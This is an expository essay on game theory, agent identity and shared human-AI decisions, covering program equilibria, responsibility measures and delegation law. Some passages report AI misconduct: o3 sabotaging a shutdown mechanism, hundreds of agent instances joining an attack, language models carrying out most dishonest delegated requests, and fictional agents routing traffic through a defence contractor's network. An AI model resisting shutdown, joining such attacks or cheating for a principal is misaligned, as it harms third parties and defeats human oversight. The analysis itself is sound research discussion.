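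Two exact copies that follow evidential decision theory earn 3 each, while two that follow causal decision theory earn 1 each. Defenders of the evidential theory have long used such results to ask why causal theorists aren't richer. Causal theorists usually reply that each cooperating copy would have earned 5 by defecting, given that the other cooperated. But exact copies can't produce that outcome unless something interferes with one of them.

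Under functional decision theory, a newer proposal, a player should choose how every instance of their decision procedure behaves. MacDermott and colleagues represent this choice as an intervention on the player's decision rule, in a graph where that rule causes the twin's. The player then cooperates to make the twin cooperate. Choosing a rule instead of a single move isn't enough, because in the ordinary physical graph neither rule causes the other. The theory also requires a "logical" notion of causation, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet say how an agent would learn such relationships from observation or experiment.

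For software, some of this is less mysterious if we treat the developer as the decision-maker. Suppose she writes the source code and will run both copies. Her choice of code causes both moves in the ordinary sense, so even under causal decision theory she should write code that cooperates if she wants the copies to earn as much as possible.

The 5/7 rule is also easy to misuse, because two players' moves can match often without either move being evidence about the other. Suppose two copies are each known to cooperate with probability 0.9, and each draws its own random number. Their moves match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, well above 5/7. But the second copy cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the first one does. Cooperating therefore yields an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting yields 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so both theories recommend defecting. Language models usually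 choose their words partly at random, so the moves of two instances of one model may be independent in the same way.

### Programs that respond to each other's code

If the players can read each other's programs, they can cooperate without any dispute about decision theory. Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, set it out as follows:

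1. Each player submits a program instead of a move.
2. Each program receives the other program's code as its input.
3. Each program stops after a finite time and returns "cooperate" or "defect".
4. The players receive the usual payoffs for those two moves.

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the actions are programs.

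The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both earn 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Switching programs changes what the opponent does, which cannot happen in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

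Readable code makes agreements possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are many unequal arrangements. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) recounts Tennenholtz's proof that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can guarantee itself 1. Two programs could therefore sustain an arrangement in which one always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4.

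CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two CliqueBots, one written in C++ and one in Python, that defect against each other even though they follow the same rule.

One repair is a program that looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Its behavior against its own copy is less obvious, because each copy's choice seems to depend on a proof about the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives that both copies cooperate in a version with no limit on proof length. Let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". If P has a proof, the program will find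 it and cooperate, so P will be true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the code alone. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, then implies that the system can prove P itself, so both copies find a proof and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues report that the result also holds with a high enough limit.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a version that Oesterheld proposed in 2019, which needs no proofs. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each step, there is a chance of ε that the program cooperates outright and ends the chain. Every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05,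 the average chain contains 20 programs.

This program cooperates only 5% of the time against a program that always defects. A player who submits the defecting program therefore earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, less than the 3 they would earn by submitting the same program as their opponent. A program that defects at random one time in ten also earns less, about 2.9, because its opponent copies some of those defections.

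Oesterheld also shows that the simulating program and the proof-seeking one form a cooperative equilibrium with each other, so the players don't have to agree on a design in advance. With three players, however, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would have to simulate two more, and the process might never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives this as the reason the 2019 approach works poorly with more than two players.

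Players seldom see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent, which may be as vague as "it comes from the same family of models". The result is Tennenholtz's game if the belief identifies the opponent exactly, and the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if it reveals nothing. In their simulations, greater transparency increased the cooperation that equilibria could sustain, as well as cooperation in populations where the more successful programs became more common.

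### Paying to simulate the other player

Simulation may take time or money, and often only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do.

In an invented example, a wholesaler decides whether to ship goods on credit to an account that a program runs. If the program pays, both sides gain 10. If it doesn't, the wholesaler loses 40 and the account's owner gains 20. If the wholesaler doesn't ship, both get 0. Without simulation, the program does better by not paying, so the wholesaler never ships.

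Now the wholesaler can pay 1 to run the program first and ship only if the program is going to pay. In equilibrium, the wholesaler checks half the time and ships without checking the other half, and the program fails to pay one time in 40. If the program always paid, the wholesaler would stop checking, and the program would then do better by keeping the goods without paying. The wholesaler's expected gain from shipping unchecked is 10 × 39/40 − 40 × 1/40 = 8.75. From checking, it is 10 × 39/40 − 1, which is also 8.75. The account's owner expects 10 whether or not the program pays. Both sides do much better than 0, but some cheating remains, and it rises with the cost of checking. If a simulation costs 4, the program fails to pay one time in ten.

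This depends on the simulation showing exactly what the program will do, including the result of any random draw, and on both sides having something to gain from trust. The fugitive at the three bridges has nothing to gain from being simulated, because a pursuer who could run him as a program would always know which bridge to wait at.

### Language models that submit programs

Until recently, people wrote the programs in this kind of research by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them. They first tested whether models could understand such programs, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and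 strategy names, and 84.2% of the time when they had also replaced every other name in the code with a random string. Models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

The researchers then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, play each other with the payoffs used above. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, the agents saw their opponent's previous program and wrote a new one in Python, and the two programs played ten rounds. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

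The deceptive agents did little better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately when others tried to exploit them. But the agents' programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first stage. The programs also became simpler, moving towards variants of "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so it needs only a record of the previous round. Repeated play can support cooperation without readable programs, so the experiment is better evidence that models can write and interpret such programs than that transparency made them cooperate. A single-round game would better test the effect of transparency.

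The results also varied with the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which types of agent would spread in a larger population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive agents could become established. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and taking the opponent's coins cost the opponent points. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in that game. Because every player was an instance of the same model, the experiments can't separate the effect of seeing an opponent's code from the effect of facing a near-copy.

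### Counting agents

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one attack. The figure of 700 is a count of running instances, but an analyst could reasonably count the actors differently. An analyst could also reasonably count the actors in more than one way in the case of the two sellers who rent one pricing program.

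| Count by | The agents that joined the attack | The two sellers' programs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | About 700 | Two | Instances can split, merge and disappear |
| Model | One, or one for each model used | One | Copies can have opposing goals |
| Shared goals | Possibly one | Two, if each maximises its own account's profit | Nobody can observe goals directly |
| Legal owner | One | Two | The owner may not have known or controlled what happened |

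Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two of these counts. "Thin" identity ties every action to a human owner, so that courts can hold people responsible. "Thick" identity groups AI systems by their goals, so that penalties can influence the systems themselves. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna and the authorities always punish Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins are happy as long as either succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing, and the authorities have to treat them as a single agent.

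The same reasoning applies to the 700 instances. According to Duclaux and colleagues, reports on the incident describe agents that ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational for each agent individually. This is puzzling if the instances were 700 players with separate payoffs, but not if they were one player, which could give up some runs as a chess player sacrifices a piece. They may also have been separate players that all cared about the same result, or that attached no value to continuing to run.

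Players with identical goals still have to coordinate if they know different things. Treating 700 instances as one player assumes that what one learns is available to the rest. Kenton and colleagues suggest that adding a condition on what each agent remembers between decisions might let their method separate agents with the same utility, such as the human and robot it treated as one agent.

There is a little evidence about whether models treat their copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. They may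 be right, but small changes in wording alter these models' behaviour for many reasons, so two rewritten prompts are not enough to establish this.

Perrier and Bennett doubt that language model agents have stable boundaries. They list four things an observer needs to identify an agent: a way to distinguish it from its surroundings, some continuity during a session, persistence from one session to another, and consistent descriptions and actions. A person's body and unified mind support these, as the law does for a corporation. Several language model agents may run on the same weights, and an observer who sends two messages intended for one agent may be unable to tell whether the same agent answered both.

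Loi's *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six more candidate boundaries, which Douglas and colleagues distinguish in *The Artificial Self* (2026): a model's weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a model together with its tools and setting. Douglas and colleagues test whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour. Loi notes that a model's willingness to adopt a boundary doesn't make it the true one. He adds that users may recognise the character in a reply as typical of Claude, Anthropic's model, but another model or a human parodist could have written it, so users can't tell from the style how many agents there are.

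Arbel and colleagues propose to let the law create the boundary, as it does for companies. People would own an "algorithmic corporation", AI systems would run it, and its actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. Because the corporation would hold money and computing power, the systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and corporations that chose badly would run out of resources. Courts could then count corporations. It is much less certain that each corporation would have one coherent set of goals, because the managing systems would have to recognise each other's goals, and Arbel and colleagues themselves describe the difficulty of observing goals as an obstacle.

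For now, the right way to count AI systems depends on the purpose. The legal owner matters for compensation, and the instance matters for reconstructing events. The model is the better unit for predicting whether many systems will make the same mistake. In a game, the analyst needs to know which decisions serve the same payoff and what information they share.

### One learning program, one agent or two

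The number of players can change even for a single program. An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has one part that chooses actions (the actor) and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring (the critic). For example, the critic might predict a reward of 8 for going left and 5 for going right. The actor goes left, and the reward turns out to be 6.

Kenton and colleagues model the actor and the critic as agents with different utilities. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it chose, here 8. The critic's utility is minus the square of its error, here −(6 − 8)² = −4. The critic therefore does best by predicting accurately, and the actor by choosing the action with the highest prediction.

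Experiments can distinguish the actor from the critic. If the researchers change how actions affect the world and hold the critic's rule fixed, the critic's best rule changes but the actor's stays the same, because the actor's utility depends only on the critic's predictions.

An analyst can also draw the graph without the critic and its predictions, keeping only the action, its result and the reward. This graph has one agent, which acts to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

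The paper also discusses an inaccurate graph that includes the critic as an agent but treats the actor as an ordinary mechanism. An analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward. So an analyst can choose how much detail to include, but can still get the number of agents wrong at that level of detail.

### People and firms with the same properties

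Copying, reading, simulation, resets and binding do not reliably distinguish machines from people. The theory of program equilibrium has always covered more than software. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions among the "programs" that players can commit to and show each other. MacDermott and colleagues come close to drawing the distinction when they write that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, while other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code.

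Most of the properties have everyday human versions. A shop that advertises "we match any competitor's price" has published a rule for responding to what others do, and customers can hold the shop to it. A chain whose branches all follow one manual has something like copies. A caller who dislikes one clerk's answer can hang up and try another, which works much like a reset if the clerks keep no notes. Even counting people can go wrong. Arbel and colleagues mention a paternity case in Brazil in which a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was the father, neither would admit it, and the court ordered both to pay child support.

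Many AI systems lack these properties from an opponent's point of view. Someone who can only send messages to a model through a company's website can't read its weights, restore its earlier state or reproduce its random choices. Binding commitments often depend on people too. Showing a rival the system's code doesn't prove how it will act unless someone, such as a court or a trusted company, guarantees that this code will run.

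The main difference is how exactly and easily an actor's reasoning can be reproduced. A firm can only approximate a rival's thinking by asking a colleague to play the rival, whereas anyone with an AI system's files can run the system itself a thousand times.

People who consult the same AI model are especially similar to copies. Suppose two sellers ask it whether to hold their prices or undercut, receive the same advice, and each independently follow it with probability 0.9. An outsider would see them make the same choice 82% of the time, as often as the two randomising copies. But a seller who has already read the advice learns nothing more about her rival from her own decision, because he will follow it with probability 0.9 whatever she does. A copy has no such advice to read first. In the example of MacDermott and colleagues, a player can find out what the shared code will do only by deciding.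 The sellers would be in a copy's position only if they also shared the way they decide whether to take the advice.

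## Who decided when a person and an AI system act together

When the owner of the seller account accepts a price that an AI system recommends, the price is a joint decision because both contributed to it. To say who made the decision, an analyst needs to know how each could affect the price and what would have happened if either had judged differently.

### Four arrangements

In an invented example, a council office pays emergency grants. A program reads each application and produces an output, M. An official may also read the application and form her own view, J, before she sees the program's output. Z is the final outcome of the application. Arrows run from the application to M and J, and the arrangements differ in how M and J lead to Z.

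In the advice case, the program recommends a decision and the official makes it. Arrows run from M and J to her decision, and only her decision has an arrow into Z. If she does nothing, the application stays in the queue.

Under *approval*, the program proposes a decision, which takes effect only if the official accepts it. Arrows run from M and J to her acceptance, and from M and her acceptance to Z. She can block the proposal but can't replace it with another. If she does nothing, the proposal lapses.

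In an override arrangement, the program's decision, M, takes effect unless the official replaces it first. X, the decision the office carries out, is the same as M if she does nothing. Arrows run from M and J to her intervention, from M and her intervention to X, and from X to Z.

In *delegation*, a principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the program acts) chooses the program's goal or instructions in advance, and the program then decides alone. In the graph, one arrow runs from the principal's choice to the program's policy, and another runs from M to Z. No person assesses the individual application, so J drops out of the graph.

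Approval corresponds to what military analysts call a human "in the loop", and override to a human "on the loop". Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, compare the two for a weapon that identifies targets automatically. If the operator always has time to respond and has the same information either way, the human contribution is the same in both cases. They differ when the operator is slow, distracted or absent, because the weapon then fires unless it requires approval.

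Langlois and Everitt formalized override in 2021 as the modified-action model, which Kenton and colleagues redraw as a causal graph. The program's decision affects the world only through X, the action carried out, which a human may have changed. The program has no information about whether the human will step in this time, but its policy can adapt to how the human usually steps in, so the graph has an arrow from the mechanism of X to the program's policy.

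This arrow makes override records hard to interpret. Suppose the official refuses any grant above £500, and the program's training rewards it for every pound paid out. The program will learn to propose £500. From then on the log contains no overrides, although her limit determines the size of every grant. An official who never opened a file would leave the same log. The two officials would act differently only if the program proposed more, such as £600, which the first would refuse and the second would approve.

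### Two counterfactual tests

An analyst can test each contributor's effect separately. One test changes the program's output while holding the official's own view fixed, and the other does the reverse. Both let her final decision change in response. If the analyst also held that decision fixed, the first test would never find any effect of the program's advice, because the advice affects the outcome only through her decision.

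| What happened | Does Z change if M changes? | Does Z change if J changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: she has only a weak view and follows the program | Yes | No |
| Advice: she finds a forged payslip and refuses against the recommendation | No | Yes |
| Approval: the program proposes a grant and she accepts it on the merits | Yes | Yes |
| Either can stop a payment for suspected fraud, and both do | No | No |

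The program clearly decided the application in the first row, and the official decided the one in the second. In the third row, both were necessary. The fourth row is a problem because the payment stopped even though apparently neither of them made a difference.

Running the tests on real decisions takes some preparation. An office can rerun a program with a different output, but it can't make an official forget a recommendation she has read. It can instead ask her to record J before she reads the recommendation, or withhold the recommendation in a random sample of cases and compare the decisions.

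*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pools more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes, online reviews and the likelihood of rearrest. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right and the person wrong (21% of all cases), people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person right (13% of all cases), they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

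We can use these figures for a rough version of the first test. The advice changed the final choice in about 0.21 × 0.34 + 0.13 × 0.20, or 10%, of all cases. The person and the AI already agreed in another 66%, so the final choice matched the advice about 76% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 76% could easily conclude that the AI was making most of the decisions.

Reports of how often people "follow" an algorithm need the same caution. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites an experiment in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. The settings differ, but both numbers could be true of the same people, because those who follow a recommendation may mostly have reached the same decision without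 it. The review also reports frequent overrides in several studies from 2025, and one study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, although it did worse when the AI was wrong, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It helps establish who decided because J is recorded before anyone can influence it.

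### When either alone would have been enough

The fourth row of the table shows a standard problem in the theory of actual causation, which deals with the causes of particular events ("her flag stopped this payment") rather than general tendencies ("flags stop payments"). Lawyers and philosophers often start from the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. When two causes are present and each is enough to produce the outcome alone, neither passes the test.

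Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* repairs the but-for test by letting the analyst apply it under a suitable contingency. If the official had not flagged the payment, it would have stopped if the program flagged it and gone out otherwise, so the program's flag is a cause. By the same reasoning, the official's flag is also a cause. Further conditions rule out contingencies that would turn bystanders into causes.

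Critics found cases where bystanders got through anyway, so Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule. The analyst may now hold other variables only at the values they actually had. An event is then a cause of an outcome if

1. both actually happened;
2. with some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing the event would have prevented the outcome;
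3. no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The program's flag alone fails the second condition, because her flag was also present and would still have stopped the payment. The two flags together pass, so the pair is the cause and each flag is part of it. In the approval case, the proposal and the acceptance are each a separate cause. Halpern and Pearl's original definition does not distinguish the two cases, because under it each event is a cause in both.

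The definition also covers a contribution that came too late. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. In the grants office, suppose the program's flag stops a payment at 9:00 and the official, who hasn't noticed, presses her own stop button at 9:05. Under the but-for test, again, neither is a cause. Halpern adds variables for whose rock actually hit, which here become "the program's stop took effect" (yes) and "the official's stop took effect" (no). If we hold the second at "no" and remove the program's flag, the payment goes out, so the flag is a cause. No similar test makes the official's button press a cause, because the program had already stopped the payment.

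This is an improvement, but it makes the answer depend on which variables the analyst includes. In the case where both flags arrive together, suppose the analyst adds the variable "the official flagged it and the program did not". The payment now stops if the program flags it or if the new variable is true. In this model the program's flag is the only cause, because the new variable was false, and when it is held false the payment stops only if the program flags it. If the analyst adds variables for all three possibilities (program only, official only, both), each flag becomes a cause.

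Halpern makes the same point with an example of lightning and an arsonist's match, and regards it as a strength because the choice of variables expresses what the modeller cares about. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective to that extent. This is awkward for an office that has to account for its decisions, because if investigators build their model from the reason codes in its log, whoever designed the codes has partly settled who "decided".

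Researchers also disagree on the definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential but says that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest, and recommends a different one.

If both flags contributed, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a way to measure how much, because it treats causation as a matter of degree. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend directly on the contributor. In an election won 11–0, five votes have to change before any one voter becomes decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning voter has a degree of 1.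 For the double flag, N is 1, so the program and the official each have a degree of 1/2. The degrees need not add up to 1, and in the approval case both contributors have a degree of 1.

A contributor's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility she should have expected, given her information. If the official thinks there is an 80% chance that the program will also flag the payment, her degree of blame for stopping it is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

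### Measuring the human share over many decisions

Douer and Meyer object that a measure of this kind applies to one known set of actions after the event. A designer wants to know beforehand how much a person will contribute on average, when the cases and responses are still uncertain. They therefore measure how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows everything the machine did.

Their unit is entropy. For an outcome Z with probabilities p,

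H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p.

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. H(Z | M) is the average entropy that remains once M is known. The human share of responsibility is

H(Z | M) / H(Z).

It is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the outcome, and 1 if the output gives no information about it.

Suppose the grants program recommends approval and refusal equally often, and the official follows it 98% of the time either way. Approvals and refusals are then equally common, so H(Z) = 1. Once the recommendation is known, the outcome matches it with probability 0.98, and the remaining entropy is

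−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.029 + 0.113 ≈ 0.14.

Her share is about 0.14, seven times the rate at which she departs from the recommendations, because rare departures are hard to predict and contribute a lot of entropy. If she followed the program 90% of the time, her share would be 0.47, and at 50% it would be 1.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to the weapon, assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and shares its designers' priorities. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20%. When it is more than three times as good, the share is close to 0, even though the operator can reverse every decision. They conclude that policies that only require a human in the loop can be misleading. A person may carry the legal blame for outcomes she barely influenced. Other researchers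 have called this position a "moral crumple zone".

One objection is that the measure counts human error as human contribution. Suppose two officials each depart from the program in 2% of cases, one because she catches forged documents and the other because he occasionally clicks the wrong button. Each has a share of 0.14. An official who ignored the program and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. This happens because the formula attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human, whatever its source. The weapon model shows the same pattern. When operator and machine are equally capable, the operator's share is 60% to 80% if both are poor and 40% to 60% if both are good.

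A defender can reply that the share measures causal influence, not merit, since a misclick that loses someone a grant did cause the refusal. That seems right, and an office could address much of the problem by reporting the share alongside the proportion of departures that were corrections.

A second problem is harder to answer in this way. The measure tracks how unpredictable a person is to someone who knows M, which is often a reasonable stand-in for her influence but isn't the same thing. If an official distrusts the program so much that she reverses every recommendation, anyone who knows M can predict Z perfectly. Her share is then 0, although every outcome would have been different without her. The share is also 0 for an official who studies each file and happens to agree with the program every time.

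### What principals decide when they delegate

When a person delegates to an AI system, their contribution comes earlier, in the instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the form of the instructions affects how honest people are. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report would have earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would have earned 60.

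In the first study, 597 people were divided into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three delegated to a program in different ways: by writing a rule for each possible roll, by choosing one of three example datasets to train it on, or by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were very similar.

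| How participants reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | 75% |
| By choosing training data | 50% |
| By setting a goal | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of spelling out a lie. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to see herself lying, but turning a dial towards profit lets her leave the details to the machine. The figures for the dial should be read with some care, because every setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. The results still held when the researchers compared the reported rolls directly and when they changed the labels on the dial.

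The program behind the dial converted the setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then picked rolls at random and adjusted them until they added up to the target. The principal therefore decided how much to overstate, but nobody decided which rolls would be false. Changing the dial would have changed the total, but another run at the same setting could have produced different false rolls with the same total.

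In the third study, principals gave instructions in ordinary language to human and machine delegates. By their own description, the 390 principals asked for dishonesty in about a quarter of their instructions, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for it more often than humans. In this die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of delegate instructions written for the other.

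A human delegate acts as an unofficial approval step because they can refuse the principal's request, and in these experiments they often did. Delegating to the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) mostly removed this step. The most effective way to restore it was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's message. General reminders about honesty did much less for the three newer models. All four models are now old, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

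Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also recounts an older experiment in which principals tended to choose the human delegates who would give least to others, so using a delegate to do something unattractive is evidently not new. Köbis and colleagues add evidence that the interface matters, and that a vague one leaves the principal responsible for an aim while the machine fills in acts she might not have been willing to specify.

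### Where institutions draw the line

Courts and regulators have to settle who decided, and they have done so differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Delegation plainly falls under the article. Advice seems to fall outside it because a person makes the final decision, but European regulators say in their guidance that a token human check is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

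The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay, and a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would lack legal protection, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

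This is close to the first counterfactual test. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. A different score would therefore usually have changed the outcome, whoever signed the refusal letter. The judgment sets no threshold for how often a lender must follow the score to count as drawing strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a firm could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision.

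The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count. The Act allows more decisions to be automated than before, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

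The percentage alone isn't enough to tell whether an official who follows the program 98% of the time is meaningfully involved in the decisions. She may be catching the 2% of cases the program gets wrong, in which case her involvement is about as meaningful as it could be, or her departures from its recommendations may be slips, in which case she is a formality. The office could find out by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones, without letting any reach an applicant, and counting how many she rejects.

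Under the EU's transaction-reporting rules (Delegated Regulation 2017/590), an investment firm must identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. The firm gives each algorithm an identifier, which must be unique to the algorithm's set of code or trading strategy. If a person and an algorithm are both involved in execution, the firm reports whichever has primary responsibility, according to criteria it fixed in advance.

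The field helps a supervisor find every trade that one faulty algorithm executed. It is weaker evidence of who decided, because two firms with identical arrangements but different criteria could report the same kind of trade differently. It also cannot record a joint decision, so a trader who accepts an algorithm's choices all day appears either as the sole decision-maker for hundreds of trades or not at all.

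### Principals, delegates and degrees

These rules reflect two views of delegation. On the first, the principal always remains the decision-maker and the machine is an elaborate instrument. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause benefit or harm. Arbel and colleagues take the second view, replying that AI systems already make countless decisions that no human conceives of, reviews or ratifies, and that this is the whole purpose of delegating to them.

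Their fictional example is a good test. In 2030, an app offers to speed up a user's home internet connection. The user taps "Yes" and declines to read the technical details. Three months later the FBI calls, because a group of AI agents had been routing traffic through a defence contractor's network. This would not have happened without the tap, so the user's choice passes the but-for test. But the user would have tapped "Yes" just the same if the agents had found a lawful route. The user decided to have a faster connection, and one or more of the agents chose the route.

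The dial experiment provides the best reason to still treat the principal as the one who decided. If the law treated the program as the author of the false reports, anyone who wanted to cheat would have a reason to give vague instructions. But a principal can be liable without having chosen each act, just as employers often answer for what their employees do at work. The first view makes sense as a rule about who must answer for the outcome, but it is wrong as a description of who chose the route or the fourth die roll. It can also be unfair to the person at the end of the process, such as an operator who approves what she cannot check.

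The other view, that authorship comes in degrees, fits the cases better, but it doesn't supply a single scale. The official who reverses every recommendation has a share of 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure and a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how predictable the outcomes are from the program's output and the second measures whether a particular outcome depended on her. Anyone who states that an official was "14% responsible" for a refusal therefore needs to say what the figure measures. If it is an average over thousands of applications, it can't be used to determine who refused a particular applicant.

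## Whether strategic behaviour reveals a human or an AI player

Even if people and AI systems play differently on average, an observer may not be able to tell which of the two a particular player is. The prices on the seller account, for example, may not be enough on their own to show whether a person or a program sets them. For comparison, men are taller than women on average, but nobody can reliably infer a stranger's sex from a height of 170 cm.

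There is good evidence for the first claim in several games. The second is much harder to support, at least for an observer who can't also talk to the player or time its replies.

### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Their moves then wouldn't distinguish a person rolling a die from a program drawing random numbers. But people don't play randomly (they favour rock on the first move, for example), so researchers can compare their patterns with those of machines.

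*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. The 129,087 human choices came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul (2024). Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, or bots, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Each model played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices.

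Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule in nine rounds out of ten. The simplest ones cycle through the three moves, and another plays whatever beats its opponent's last move. The other eight bots count patterns in the opponent's play and counter the move they predict. Random play wins a third of the rounds against any of these bots, while a player who knew a bot's fixed rule could win about nine rounds in ten against it.

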